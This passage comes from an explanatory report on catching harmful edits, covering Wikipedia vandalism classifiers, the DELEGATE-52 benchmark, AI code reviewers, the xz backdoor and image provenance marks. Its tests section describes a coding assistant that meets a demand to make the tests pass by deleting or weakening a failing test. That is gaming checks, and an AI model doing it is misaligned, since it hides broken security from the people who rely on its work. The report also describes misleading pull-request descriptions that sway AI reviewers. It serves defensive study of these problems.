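| ORES | 0.84 | 0.70 | 22% | 31% |
| New model | 0.88 | 0.79 | 28% | 43% |

The crude rule does surprisingly well across all editors, although it ignores what the edit says. Much of the apparent skill at judging edits can therefore come from information about who made them. The new model improves most on edits by anonymous editors, where that information doesn't help. Even so, a patroller trying to find three-quarters of the bad edits would have to open between three and four edits for each bad one.

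Anonymous edits are worse on average, but ORES exaggerates the difference. In the test data, people had reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as those by registered users, while ORES flagged them 20 times as often. The new model's ratio is 9.5. A version without any facts about the editor has a ratio of 3.1, but its AUROC falls to 0.84. The figure of 7.9 may itself be too high, because patrollers who used ORES saw more anonymous edits near the top of their lists and so may have caught more of the bad ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues also cite earlier research that identifies this kind of quality control as a reason newcomers leave.

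Deletions were the hardest text changes to judge. The language model that scored removed text had an AUROC of 0.66, compared with about 0.74 for inserted text and for changed sentences. This is probably because the model saw only the removed text, and whether a deletion does harm depends on the rest of the article.

A plausible false edit can get past all these systems. Suppose a registered user with a long record changes a composer's year of birth from 1862 to 1868. The edit contains no rude words and hardly changes the size of the page, and none of these classifiers looks the year up. If no reader notices, nobody reverts the edit, so it counts as a good edit in the data. The measured recall therefore covers only the bad edits that people found, and true recall is probably lower.

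Wikimedia has since moved its models to Lift Wing, the platform where the 2023 team first tried theirs. By 2025, Wikipedias in several languages were using a tool called Automoderator, which reverts edits whose "revert risk" score passes a threshold the community chooses. ClueBot NG was still running on English Wikipedia. In March 2026, English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. It made exceptions for translating articles and for copyediting one's own text, though the copyediting exception is safe only if the model doesn't change the facts.

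### DELEGATE-52

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well models preserve a document over a long series of edits. In their test, DELEGATE-52, published in April 2026, a model makes an edit and then reverses it, so nobody has to write a correct version of every edited document for comparison. For example, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, the same model merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it does both correctly, the result matches the original.

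Call the original s, the model M, the instruction x₁ and the reverse instruction x₂. The reconstructed document and its score are

s′ = M(M(s, x₁), x₂) and score = 100 × sim(s, s′),

where sim is the structured similarity, from 0 to 1. The test has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, genealogy and music notation, with 5 to 10 reversible edits for each set. The researchers ran 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. They also gave the models related documents that weren't needed for the task, as might happen in an office.

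The table gives the average scores of the three best models and two others. The last column is the share of runs in which the score fell by at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
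| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

The three best models lost an average of about 25 points, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. The score is a weighted similarity, so the 25-point loss, which the paper describes as corruption of 25% of document content, doesn't mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed the difference.

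The errors were infrequent but severe. For the three best models, drops of at least 10 points accounted for 81 to 86% of the total loss. A structured comparison after each round trip should reveal a drop that large, but it could miss the smaller losses, which can still add up.

The paper's claim that errors compound is a little too strong for the overall scores. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% in the first round trip. At that rate, ten trips would leave 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%. Repetition may explain part of the gap, since most sets had fewer than ten different edits, so the models had to repeat some. In a smaller experiment, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated the same edit and its reverse ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied.

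The leading models did most of their damage to content that remained in the document. For the two Claude models, missing items such as ingredients or ledger entries accounted for only 22 to 27% of the loss. The researchers estimated this by counting the items before and after, which misses a deletion if the model also invented an item, so the true share may be higher. But a checker that only counts items would miss most of the damage.

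Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98 on it after 20 edits. Even the best model reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally preserved repetitive, highly structured documents better than prose. Length also mattered, with GPT-5.4 finishing at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000.

Four GPT models also took the test with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. They scored about 6 points lower on average than without tools, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. One reason may be that the models mostly used the tools to write out files by hand, and made limited use of code that could have changed one part and left the rest alone. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and says that the test's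 simple set-up doesn't represent commercial products, which can add verification steps and specialised tools. This caution seems fair, but it also means that the test can't show how well those additions work.

Scores were much lower in a small test on image editing, where the best of nine models scored about 30 after 20 edits. Half of that score measures structural similarity and the other half compares colours and individual pixels, so harmless changes from regenerating a picture also lower it. The image scores are therefore not comparable with the document scores.

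### Can a general-purpose judge replace the parsers?

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether a general measure of similarity could replace them. They compared each of 9,851 reconstructed documents with its original. Some measures counted shared characters or words, and others compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to rate from 0 to 100 how close the two versions were in meaning.

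The researchers then calculated the rank correlation ρ between each measure and the structured score. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and ρ² is the share of the variation in one ranking that the other explains.

GPT-5.4 came closest, with ρ = 0.634 on all the documents, so it explained about 40% of the variation (0.634²). On a harder set, in which the reconstructed document was within 20% of the original's length, its ρ was 0.474 and it explained only 22%. Measures of shared text had a ρ of about 0.40 on that set, or 16% of the variation. The paper's statement that general measures capture at most 25% of the variance is therefore true only for the harder set. But that set matters more for a checker, because a word count would show that half a document is missing.

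The measures also failed in different ways. Those based on shared text gave low scores to documents with harmless changes in wording, which a diff would also flag. GPT-5.4 and the embeddings tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. A capable language model can tell that 0.2 kg and 200 g are the same amount, but when rating a whole document it may miss an error like the 800 g of butter.

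The comparison treats the structured score as correct, although the researchers acknowledge that their parsers have gaps. Those gaps could explain some of the disagreement, and only independent human ratings would show how much. GPT-5.4 also had to give one number for the whole document. It might do better if it received a diff and judged each change separately, but the paper doesn't test this. Cost is a weaker objection to using the judge. At roughly $4 to $5 per 1,000 comparisons, it was too expensive for the researchers' large experiment, but someone checking one lease would pay only about half a cent.

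### Newer models

Microsoft's notes include no scores for later models, but other editing tests cover newer systems. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word and checked the results with a structured comparison of the objects and properties Word uses. If a system types bullet characters instead of creating a list, the page looks right but the check fails, because Word won't treat those lines as a list. The checks also cover relevant parts that should stay the same, such as the surrounding text or the size of a table.

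Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of the tasks, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people and 66.7% for the next best system, Codex with GPT-5.6. On tasks that combined several edits, Claude passed 84.4% and the people passed 69.4%. This suggests the best systems now handle short editing jobs about as well as people do. These results are weak evidence about DELEGATE-52, because even the combined tasks are much shorter than a chain of 20 edits. In *DocOps*, the best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues found that success dropped sharply on longer jobs.

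### What a round trip can't test

A round trip only works for edits that have an inverse. If a model cuts a report to half its length or makes a letter friendlier, no instruction can recover the exact original from the result. Likewise, if a summary says "The compound slows memory loss" and leaves out "in mice," nobody could restore the missing words from the summary alone. Laban and colleagues made some edits reversible by having the model save what would otherwise be lost. A model that reorders the sections of a document, for example, can store the old order in a separate file. This makes more kinds of edits testable but changes the task, because few users would ask for such a file.

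A good score doesn't prove that the first edit was right. Suppose a model converts a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong exchange rate and records the rate in the file. The reverse edit can then use the same wrong rate and restore every dollar amount, even though the euro figures were false. The researchers reasonably consider it very unlikely that random errors would cancel out, but this error is systematic.

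A model could also get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. It labeled 93.8% of them as at least partly attempted, so the models rarely skipped an edit entirely. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

A round trip is also easier to check than a single edit. It should leave the document unchanged, so every difference in meaning is an error. With a single edit, the user wanted some of the differences, so the checker has to compare each one with the instruction. An instruction like "Make the lease clearer" is little help in deciding whether a reworded clause is an improvement or a new obligation.

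### Errors in sentences that didn't change

Sometimes the error is in text that the edit should have changed but didn't. Suppose a scientist corrects the number of patients in a paper from 400 to 40, but the discussion still refers to "our large sample". The diff marks only the corrected number. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether AI editors update the statements that depend on a corrected fact. On the hardest cases, where the connection is implicit or freely worded, the best of five systems missed roughly 30% of the necessary changes.

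A checker could find this contradiction in the new version alone, because 40 patients are not a large sample. The diff is still useful because it shows which fact changed, so the checker can search the rest of the paper for sentences that rely on it.

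## Can classifiers that read code changes pick out the harmful ones?

Code has the same problem as the paper with 40 patients, because a change in one place can break something nobody edited. The web shop's invoice function is a simpler case, since the harm lies in the change itself. Here is the assistant's diff, with a minus sign in front of the deleted line:

```
  def get_invoice(user, invoice_id):
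-     require_owner(user, invoice_id)
      return load("invoices", invoice_id)
```

The two remaining lines are valid code. The shop probably loads its product pages with a function that has the same structure and needs no permission check, because anyone may view the products. A classifier that flagged every function without a check would flag much of the program. The word "invoices" might make a careful reader suspicious, but only the diff shows that someone once thought this function needed a check.

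### When the diff looks harmless too

Sometimes the diff doesn't help either, because the bug depends on code the change didn't touch. Wasmtime runs code in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. The code stores some of its data in numbered tables. It can define its own tables and import others, so a table it defines has one number among all the tables and another among only those it defined. A change to Wasmtime made one function take the second number, but an unchanged caller still passed the first. If the code imported two tables, then counting from 0, the first table it defined was number 2 among all the tables and number 0 among its own, so the function opened the wrong table.

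*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this flaw as an example. Every line of such a diff can be correct, because the error comes from combining the changed function with an unchanged caller. A classifier that reads only the diff is not given that caller, just as a classifier that reads only the output is not given the deleted check.

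### What a classifier can read

Programmers record their work in commits, which are saved sets of changes to one or more files, each with an author, a date and a short message such as "Simplify invoice lookup". They open a pull request to propose one or more commits to a project, so that other people can review the changes before merging them.

A classifier may receive only the diff, or it may also receive the commit message, the surrounding code and the project's history. In the invoice case, the surrounding code shows whether another check makes the deletion harmless. The commit message gives the author's reason, which may be false. The history can include who the author is and what they have contributed before. *Favia* (Storhaug, Sun and Li, 2026) describes earlier classifiers that used the author's experience and the time of submission, much as Wikipedia's classifiers use facts about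 the editor.

### Finding security fixes

Much of the research is on detecting commits that fix security flaws, because users need to install those fixes quickly. Public warnings come out a median of 25 days after the fix, and some fixes never get one.

Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, merged 20 collections containing more than 180,000 commits and trained 270 models with 125 million to 80 billion parameters. The table shows the results for CodeBERT, one of the smallest. "Known projects" means the training and test commits came from the same projects. The last two columns give the share of security fixes missed when the false positive rate was at most 0.5%.

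| What the model read | F1, known projects | F1, new projects | Missed, known projects | Missed, new projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.88 | 0.76 | 39% | 69% |
| Message only | 0.86 | 0.77 | 47% | 67% |
| Diff only | 0.64 | 0.53 | 85% | 99% |

Hiding the message severely hurt the classifier's performance, while hiding the code had little effect. Even a simple program that weighted the words in the message reached an F1 of 0.70 on new projects. This result is partly circular, because the fixes in several of the collections had been found by searching messages for keywords. Developers who fix a flaw without announcing it leave those words out, so a classifier that depends on them fails on the fixes that users are least likely to hear about.

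Larger models did better with code alone, but every model that Loose and colleagues trained this way still missed at least 80% of the fixes at a false positive rate of 0.5%. In a project with 10,000 commits, 100 of them fixes, such a model would find at most 20 fixes and wrongly flag about 50 other commits, so less than a third of its flags would be correct.

Errors in the labels may explain a good part of the 80%. Two security experts checked a sample that included about 66 supposedly harmless commits and judged five of those (7.6%) to be mislabelled. If that share held throughout, a perfect classifier would flag the unlabelled fixes too, and the test would count them as false alarms. To keep its false-alarm rate under 0.5%, it could flag only about one in 15 of them (0.5/7.6). If it scored all fixes alike, it would then appear to miss about 93% of the labelled ones. The real effect should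 be smaller, because the unlabelled fixes are probably less obvious and score lower. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only five commits.

A manual review of the largest model's mistakes found that, where the labels were most reliable, 54% of the missed fixes had no decisive sign in the diff. For example, a fix in the networking software Heimdal corrected a condition in one function, but the crash it prevented happened in another, unchanged function.

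Giving the model more code did not reliably improve results at the strict false positive rate. Loose and colleagues tried adding related lines from the same function, and also tested a system that adds connected code from other files. The people reviewing the mistakes spent most of their time finding the relevant context, so choosing that context may be the difficult part.

Newer general-purpose models are hard to test on old fixes. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 only a diff, it repeatedly answered with the flaw's official catalogue number or the commit's identifier, so these fixes were evidently in its training data.

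Test scores also depend on the choice of harmless commits. Storhaug and colleagues study a related task, in which the classifier is given a flaw and must find the commit that fixed it. F1 scores were up to 95% higher when the wrong candidates were drawn at random, as in many tests, than when they came from a realistic search. A random commit might change a button's colour, while the wrong candidates in a realistic search often concern code and problems similar to those in the real fix.

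### Is a harmful change a fix in reverse?

Swapping the two sides of a diff turns every deleted line into an added one. Deleting the check from the invoice function is harmful and restoring it is a fix, so the same pair of files gives an example of each. This helps researchers because projects announce many of their fixes but rarely the commits that introduced the problems.

A reversed fix doesn't resemble the harmful commit if the harm arrived with new code. Suppose a developer wrote the invoice function without a check. The harmful commit added 40 lines and deleted none, and the fix a year later added one line. Reversing that fix produces a commit that deletes the check, but nobody made such a commit. A classifier trained on reversed fixes would learn to flag deletions and could easily miss the 40 new lines.

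Commit messages also don't help a classifier find harmful changes the way they help it find fixes. A fix may have the message "prevent access to other users' invoices", but someone who breaks that check by accident writes something like "simplify lookup".

Code also changes between the harmful commit and the fix. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six detectors on functions as they stood just before a fix, then tested them on other pre-fix functions and on functions as they stood when the flaw first appeared. LineVul, the best detector on the pre-fix functions, found 63.7% of the flaws in them but only 3.0% in the early versions. ReVeal's rate fell much less, from 36.9% to 29.7%. Two detectors did slightly better on the early versions, but both found fewer than one in five flaws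 in either group.

These detectors read single functions, not diffs, so the study can't show how well a diff-aware classifier would work. But it shows that code from just before a fix can be a poor substitute for code from the time of the harm. When Qi and colleagues added early versions to the training data, LineVul found 24% of the early flaws, but its precision fell from 93% to 32%.

To get those early versions, someone has to trace each fix back to the commit that caused the flaw. The standard method, SZZ, looks up which commit first added the lines that the fix deleted. This doesn't work if the fix only adds lines, as restoring the permission check would. Of the 557 recent fixes in the researchers' main collection, 87 only added lines. Their own method, D-SZZ, works out which data the fix protects and traces the code that uses that data. It found the right commit for 72.7% of these fixes,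 compared with 59.1% for the best earlier method, but only 29% of the commits it identified were correct, so labels made this way still need checking by hand.

### Looking for the commit that caused the flaw

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents*, present VIC-RAGENT, a system that uses a general-purpose language model, without additional training, to investigate each commit in steps. One agent describes how the changed code connects to the rest of the file, and another compares the commit message with what the commit does. A third lists everything that might be a flaw, checks each one again, using a similar past case if there is one, and then makes a cautious final decision.

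The researchers tested VIC-RAGENT on 241 commits, 106 of which introduced a flaw. The table compares it with the best of three simpler methods for each language model, and the last row gives the results of flagging every commit.

| Language model | Best simpler method, F1 | VIC-RAGENT, F1 | VIC-RAGENT, precision | VIC-RAGENT, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33% | 57% | 70% | 48% |
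| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen-Plus | 55% | 66% | 76% | 58% |
| None, flag everything | | 61% | 44% | 100% |

VIC-RAGENT's F1 is 1.2 to 1.7 times that of the best simpler method, but flagging every commit gives a higher F1 than two of its three versions (last row), because nearly half of the commits were harmful. F1 is a poor guide on such data. Two of the versions did learn something, since their precision was 70 to 76%, well above the share of harmful commits.

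Harmful commits are much rarer in practice than in the test. With DeepSeek, VIC-RAGENT wrongly flagged 22 of the 135 harmless commits, or 16%. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 commits were harmful, it would correctly flag 48 of them and raise about 1,600 false alarms. There might be fewer false alarms than that, since all the harmless commits in the test were security fixes, which probably look more suspicious than a change to a button. However, the researchers used the correct answers to remove mistaken reports from the system's store of past cases, and a deployed system would need people to find those mistakes.

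Trained classifiers also perform poorly when harmful commits are rare. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. A perfect classifier scores 1. Under realistic conditions, scores fell by 89 to 98%, and the best scores were 0.134 for the video software FFmpeg and 0.031 for the Linux kernel.

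### AI reviewers and the deleted check

Companies now sell AI reviewers that read a pull request, explore the rest of the program and write comments. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reviewer called PRGuard and a benchmark called MalPR-Bench, which is the test closest to the invoice example. The researchers made 37 of the benchmark's pull requests by reversing part of a real security fix, so that the diff shows a protection being removed. PRGuard identified the resulting flaw in all 37, both with GPT-5.5 and with DeepSeek v4-pro as its language model.

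A good reviewer with access to the diff can recognise a deleted safeguard quite reliably, though with 37 cases the true rate could be as low as about 92%. PRGuard didn't always block a pull request after recognising the flaw. It blocked only 26 with GPT-5.5 and 33 with DeepSeek. These pull requests were also reversed fixes, and an accidental deletion in the middle of a large cleanup might be harder to notice.

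PRGuard did much worse when a necessary protection was missing but the diff didn't show anyone removing it. The researchers made seven such cases by leaving one protection out of a real fix, and PRGuard identified three of them with either model. A diff shows a deleted check but not one that nobody wrote, so the reviewer has to infer that the check should exist, perhaps because a similar function elsewhere has one.

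PRGuard also wrongly blocked 3 (8%) of the 37 matching pull requests that contained the complete fix. These all involved security code, so the rate is probably lower for ordinary changes. But false alarms could still outnumber correct blocks where few pull requests remove a safeguard.

The researchers also tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 31 other harmful pull requests. It identified 16 of the 24 flaws whose evidence was in files the pull request changed, and none of the seven whose evidence was elsewhere. The sample is small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

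A reviewer can also block a harmful change for the wrong reason. In one case, a new feature let users resume a saved job by supplying its number, and an unchanged function loaded the job without checking which project it belonged to. CodeRabbit blocked the change because of an unrelated problem with how the page displayed secrets. If the developer had fixed only that, users could still have opened jobs from other people's projects. Across the 14 cases with a missing protection, CodeRabbit blocked nine changes but identified the actual flaw in only three.

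### Real mistakes in large programs

Yang and colleagues built their test, SecPRBench, from 265 real changes instead of reversed fixes. The changes come from nine projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. All but seven introduced a security flaw that someone later repaired, and those seven were repairs that failed to remove a flaw. For most cases, the researchers ran an attack or a test input on the versions before the change, after it and after the repair, to confirm that the flaw was absent, then present, then absent again.

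Each AI reviewer received the diff, the message and the whole program, and got credit only for explaining the actual flaw. The table shows six of the eight models. The third column gives the share of changes for which the reviewer's first comment explained the flaw. It is a range because the records don't always show which comment earned credit.

| Model | Flaws found | Right on the first comment | Estimated cost per change |
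|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46 to 56% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45 to 57% | $0.60 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50 to 58% | $4.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47 to 55% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44 to 46% | $0.74 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20 to 27% | $3.33 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be chance, but progress has been quick. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 sol found all but four of the flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had found, plus 58 that the older model had missed.

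In 68% of the misses, the reviewer commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing at memory that the program would later release. All eight reviewers commented on the right file, but four of them wrongly reported that the program never released the memory.

Flaws spread over several files were harder to find. Averaged over the models, reviewers found about seven in ten flaws that involved one file, but fewer than four in ten that involved five or more. Combined, the eight models missed 23 of the 265 flaws.

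These results look far better than those of the trained classifiers, but the two tests measure different things. Every change in SecPRBench contained a flaw, a reviewer could list several suspicions, and nobody measured a false positive rate. The researchers also ran the reviewers on repaired versions of the changes, and no reviewer was credited with finding the flaw that had been removed. But about three-quarters of those reviews still raised some problem in a file that had contained the flaw. Some of these warnings may be correct, since a repaired change can have other flaws, but nobody checked how many were.

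Specialized security tools didn't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, but at about ten times the cost and with more comments. The two tools may have different thresholds for reporting a problem, and without a false positive rate it's impossible to say which is better.

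Reviewers seem to do worse on ordinary bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 584 pull requests that each contained a known defect. The best reviewer found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Ordinary bugs may be harder to find because they can be any difference between what the code does and what someone wanted, whereas a search for security flaws is limited to a known kind of problem.

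### Does the description sway the reviewer?

The author of a pull request also writes its description, so a dishonest author can use it to influence the reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several studies in which text around the code, including descriptions written to mislead, changed AI reviewers' verdicts. One of those studies concludes that such text has less effect on how well a model separates flawed code from sound code than on how readily it flags code, which resembles someone else moving the classifier's threshold. Another study, with 100 samples, found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. The risk is real, but its size for current models is uncertain.

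An operator could hide the description, but would lose useful evidence. A mismatch between the description and the diff is suspicious, such as a "fix a typo" message on a diff that deletes a permission check. Removing the agent that compares the two lowered VIC-RAGENT's recall slightly, from 48% to 45%. A reasonable compromise would be to review the code once without the description and once with it, and have a person look at any change that passes only with the description.

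### Deleted and weakened tests

Programmers write tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and check the result. The web shop might have one that requests another customer's invoice and passes only if the request is refused. After the assistant deletes the permission check, this test fails. If someone has told the assistant to make all the tests pass, it can either restore the check or delete the test.

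After the second choice, an automatic system that checks only the final result finds 214 passing tests and no failures. Only the diff shows that there used to be 215 tests. The assistant could also keep the test but weaken it, for example by accepting either a refusal or the invoice, which would leave the number of tests unchanged.

Removing a test is often right, because the feature it checked may be gone. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that adding a test is largely self-contained, while changing or deleting one requires understanding what it checks and why it should change. A classifier can easily find the deleted tests in a diff, but deciding which deletions were justified is harder because it requires the same understanding.

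The available figures describe how agents handle tests in general. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), half of the agents' pull requests that changed tested code didn't change any tests. In the Java pull requests that failed to improve test coverage, agents deleted 2.6 times as many tests as they added. That count includes tests for code that no longer exists, so it doesn't show that agents were hiding failures.

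Even when nobody has touched the tests, they can still pass on a faulty change, because a test can't fail on a line it never runs. In the same study, the existing tests ran only 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java and 27.0% in Python.

Agents also use more mocks, which are stand-ins for real parts of a program. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Mocks are normal and useful because they let a test run without, for example, charging a real credit card. But if the invoice test replaces the permission system with a mock that always refuses strangers, it may pass whether or not the real system works.

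A fairly simple safeguard is to run the old tests on the new code. If the assistant deleted or weakened the invoice test, the original test still fails and someone can look into it. This compares how the two versions behave, so it works even if the diff is too long to read. But it produces false alarms whenever the developer meant to change the behaviour, and it can't help if the old version had no test for the check.

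### The part of xz that no commit contained

All these methods rely on the code people review being the code they install. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that this had not been true of xz, a widely used compression tool. Freund had noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power. In one measurement, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. The cause was a backdoor, hidden code that interfered with how the login program checks users' keys.

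Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed files for testing xz, although no test in version 5.6.0 used them. A compression tool needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, so a commit that adds a few looks ordinary. Neither a person nor a classifier can read the files' contents in a diff.

The instruction that activated these files was one line in a script that prepares the software for building. That line was only in the release archives, the packages that the project publishes for people to download and build. In a follow-up message, Freund (2024) explained that building xz directly from the repository would not insert the backdoor, even with the malicious files present.

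A classifier that read every commit could at best have flagged the unused test files. It could not have found the line that activated them, because no commit contained it. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed the line, but also many harmless differences, since release archives usually include generated build scripts that are not in the repository.

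## What if the original is missing, or is the wrong thing to compare with?

Anyone could have compared the xz release archive with the repository, because both were public. But someone who sees an edited photo on X usually has only the edited version, and someone who gets a summary by email may not have the paper. The service that edited the photo had both versions at the time, so it is in the best position to compare them, while everyone else has to work out where the output came from.

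For a summary, a link to the paper is often enough. Pictures are harder, because people repost them without links. The table shows what the main remedies can reveal about a picture.

| Remedy | Was AI used? | Which original? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed edit history (C2PA) | Yes, if the editing tool recorded it | Sometimes | Roughly, for example "edited" |
| Invisible watermark (SynthID) | Yes, if the tool adds one | Only if the watermark points to a record | No |
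| Search for the original | No | Yes, if the search finds it | Yes, after a comparison |

Only the last column would show that the tears in Levy Armstrong's arrest photo had been added. Knowing that AI was used is less informative, because AI is also used to brighten the sky in holiday photos.

### Signed edit histories

C2PA is a standard for attaching a signed record to a picture or video, and is named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Suppose an editing program replaces the background of a photo. The program writes a record of the edit, which can also identify the earlier photo. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the edited picture, and signs the record with a secret key. If anyone alters the picture afterward, the hash no longer matches. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate.

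The record is metadata, stored in the file but not in the visible picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. Many websites also remove it. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted an AI video with a C2PA record on eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

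Platforms have improved since then. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 pictures and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). Instagram labelled 14 of 17 as AI, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8, or 61% overall. When the researchers downloaded the posts, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect those companies' marks. A platform can evidently read the metadata, add a label and then discard the metadata, so the next site to receive the picture has less information for identifying it as AI-made.

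Some failures happen because companies write and read different kinds of metadata. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found in October 2025 that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts. By its second audit in March 2026, four of the five had improved, but Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Instagram seemed to read ordinary photo metadata but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse. In the September test, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it has probably begun to read more kinds of marks.

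These tests used fresh files whose marks nobody had tried to remove. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined ordinary posts on subjects such as war and elections, where platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the researchers identified.

A missing record means very little, because few images have one. In mid-2026, only 15 of the 6,845 images in a sample did, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing the record is so easy that a checker would have to treat its absence as suspicious, which makes sense only if people sign genuine pictures. A checker that did this now would suspect 99.8% of the images in IPTC's sample.

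A valid record can also mislead. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), researchers attached signed records to 500 images with an invisible watermark. The records mentioned editing but not AI. The signatures were still valid, because a signature confirms who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is complete. Comparing each record with the image's watermark would have exposed the omission.

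### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, uses two neural networks. The encoder f makes tiny changes to a picture x, and the decoder g learns to recognise pictures that contain them. During training, a program also applies a random alteration τ, such as cropping or compression, and adjusts both networks towards

g(τ(f(x))) = marked and g(τ(x)) = unmarked, with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε,

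where d measures how different the marked picture looks and ε is the largest difference the designers accept.

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the system on 10,000 photos with 30 kinds of alteration. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 99.98% of the marked pictures on average, and 99.72% when each alteration was at its strongest. The next best system detected 90.6% and 83.4%, respectively. A false positive rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 false alarms per million unmarked photos, which matters if a platform checks every upload.

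The watermark has also worked outside the laboratory. In 2026 it exposed a hoax picture of US Senator Mitch McConnell that people had screenshotted and shared on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

A watermark decoder never receives the original, so it can't tell whether an edit added tears to a face or brightened the sky. The watermark that Gowal and colleagues tested can carry 136 bits of information, which is far too little for a copy of the original but enough for a reference number. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes using a watermark to point to a signed record, so that a checker can recover the record after a website has removed it from the picture. OpenAI puts C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark on pictures from ChatGPT, though it says there is "no single solution to provenance".

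Many edits carry no readable watermark, because the editing tool may not add one or the edit may be too small. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of recolouring a small flower in the background, and an erased stop sign in the distance might be no larger. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer AI generators to add machine-readable marks, with four extra months for existing systems. This should mean fewer unmarked pictures, but someone who wants to deceive can still look for a tool that doesn't comply. People can also forge a watermark on a genuine photo to make it look like AI.

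The marks can also be hard to read. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one. The conflicting results for the White House photo may have come partly from reporters having to run the test through Google's chatbot Gemini, which was supposed to consult the SynthID detector. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini didn't mention SynthID when it called the photo authentic. In a third answer, Gemini did mention SynthID and said that Google's AI had not made the picture. In July, Lead Stories (2026) reported that Gemini had mixed up SynthID results within a single chat, a fault that Google says it has fixed. Google is now opening a separate detector to everyone, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. That should remove the chatbot as a source of error.

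### Searching for the original

If a search finds the original, a checker can compare the two versions. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. The search suits a case like Levy Armstrong's, where Noem had posted the earlier photo publicly. A search would not find a photo that someone took from a private chat.

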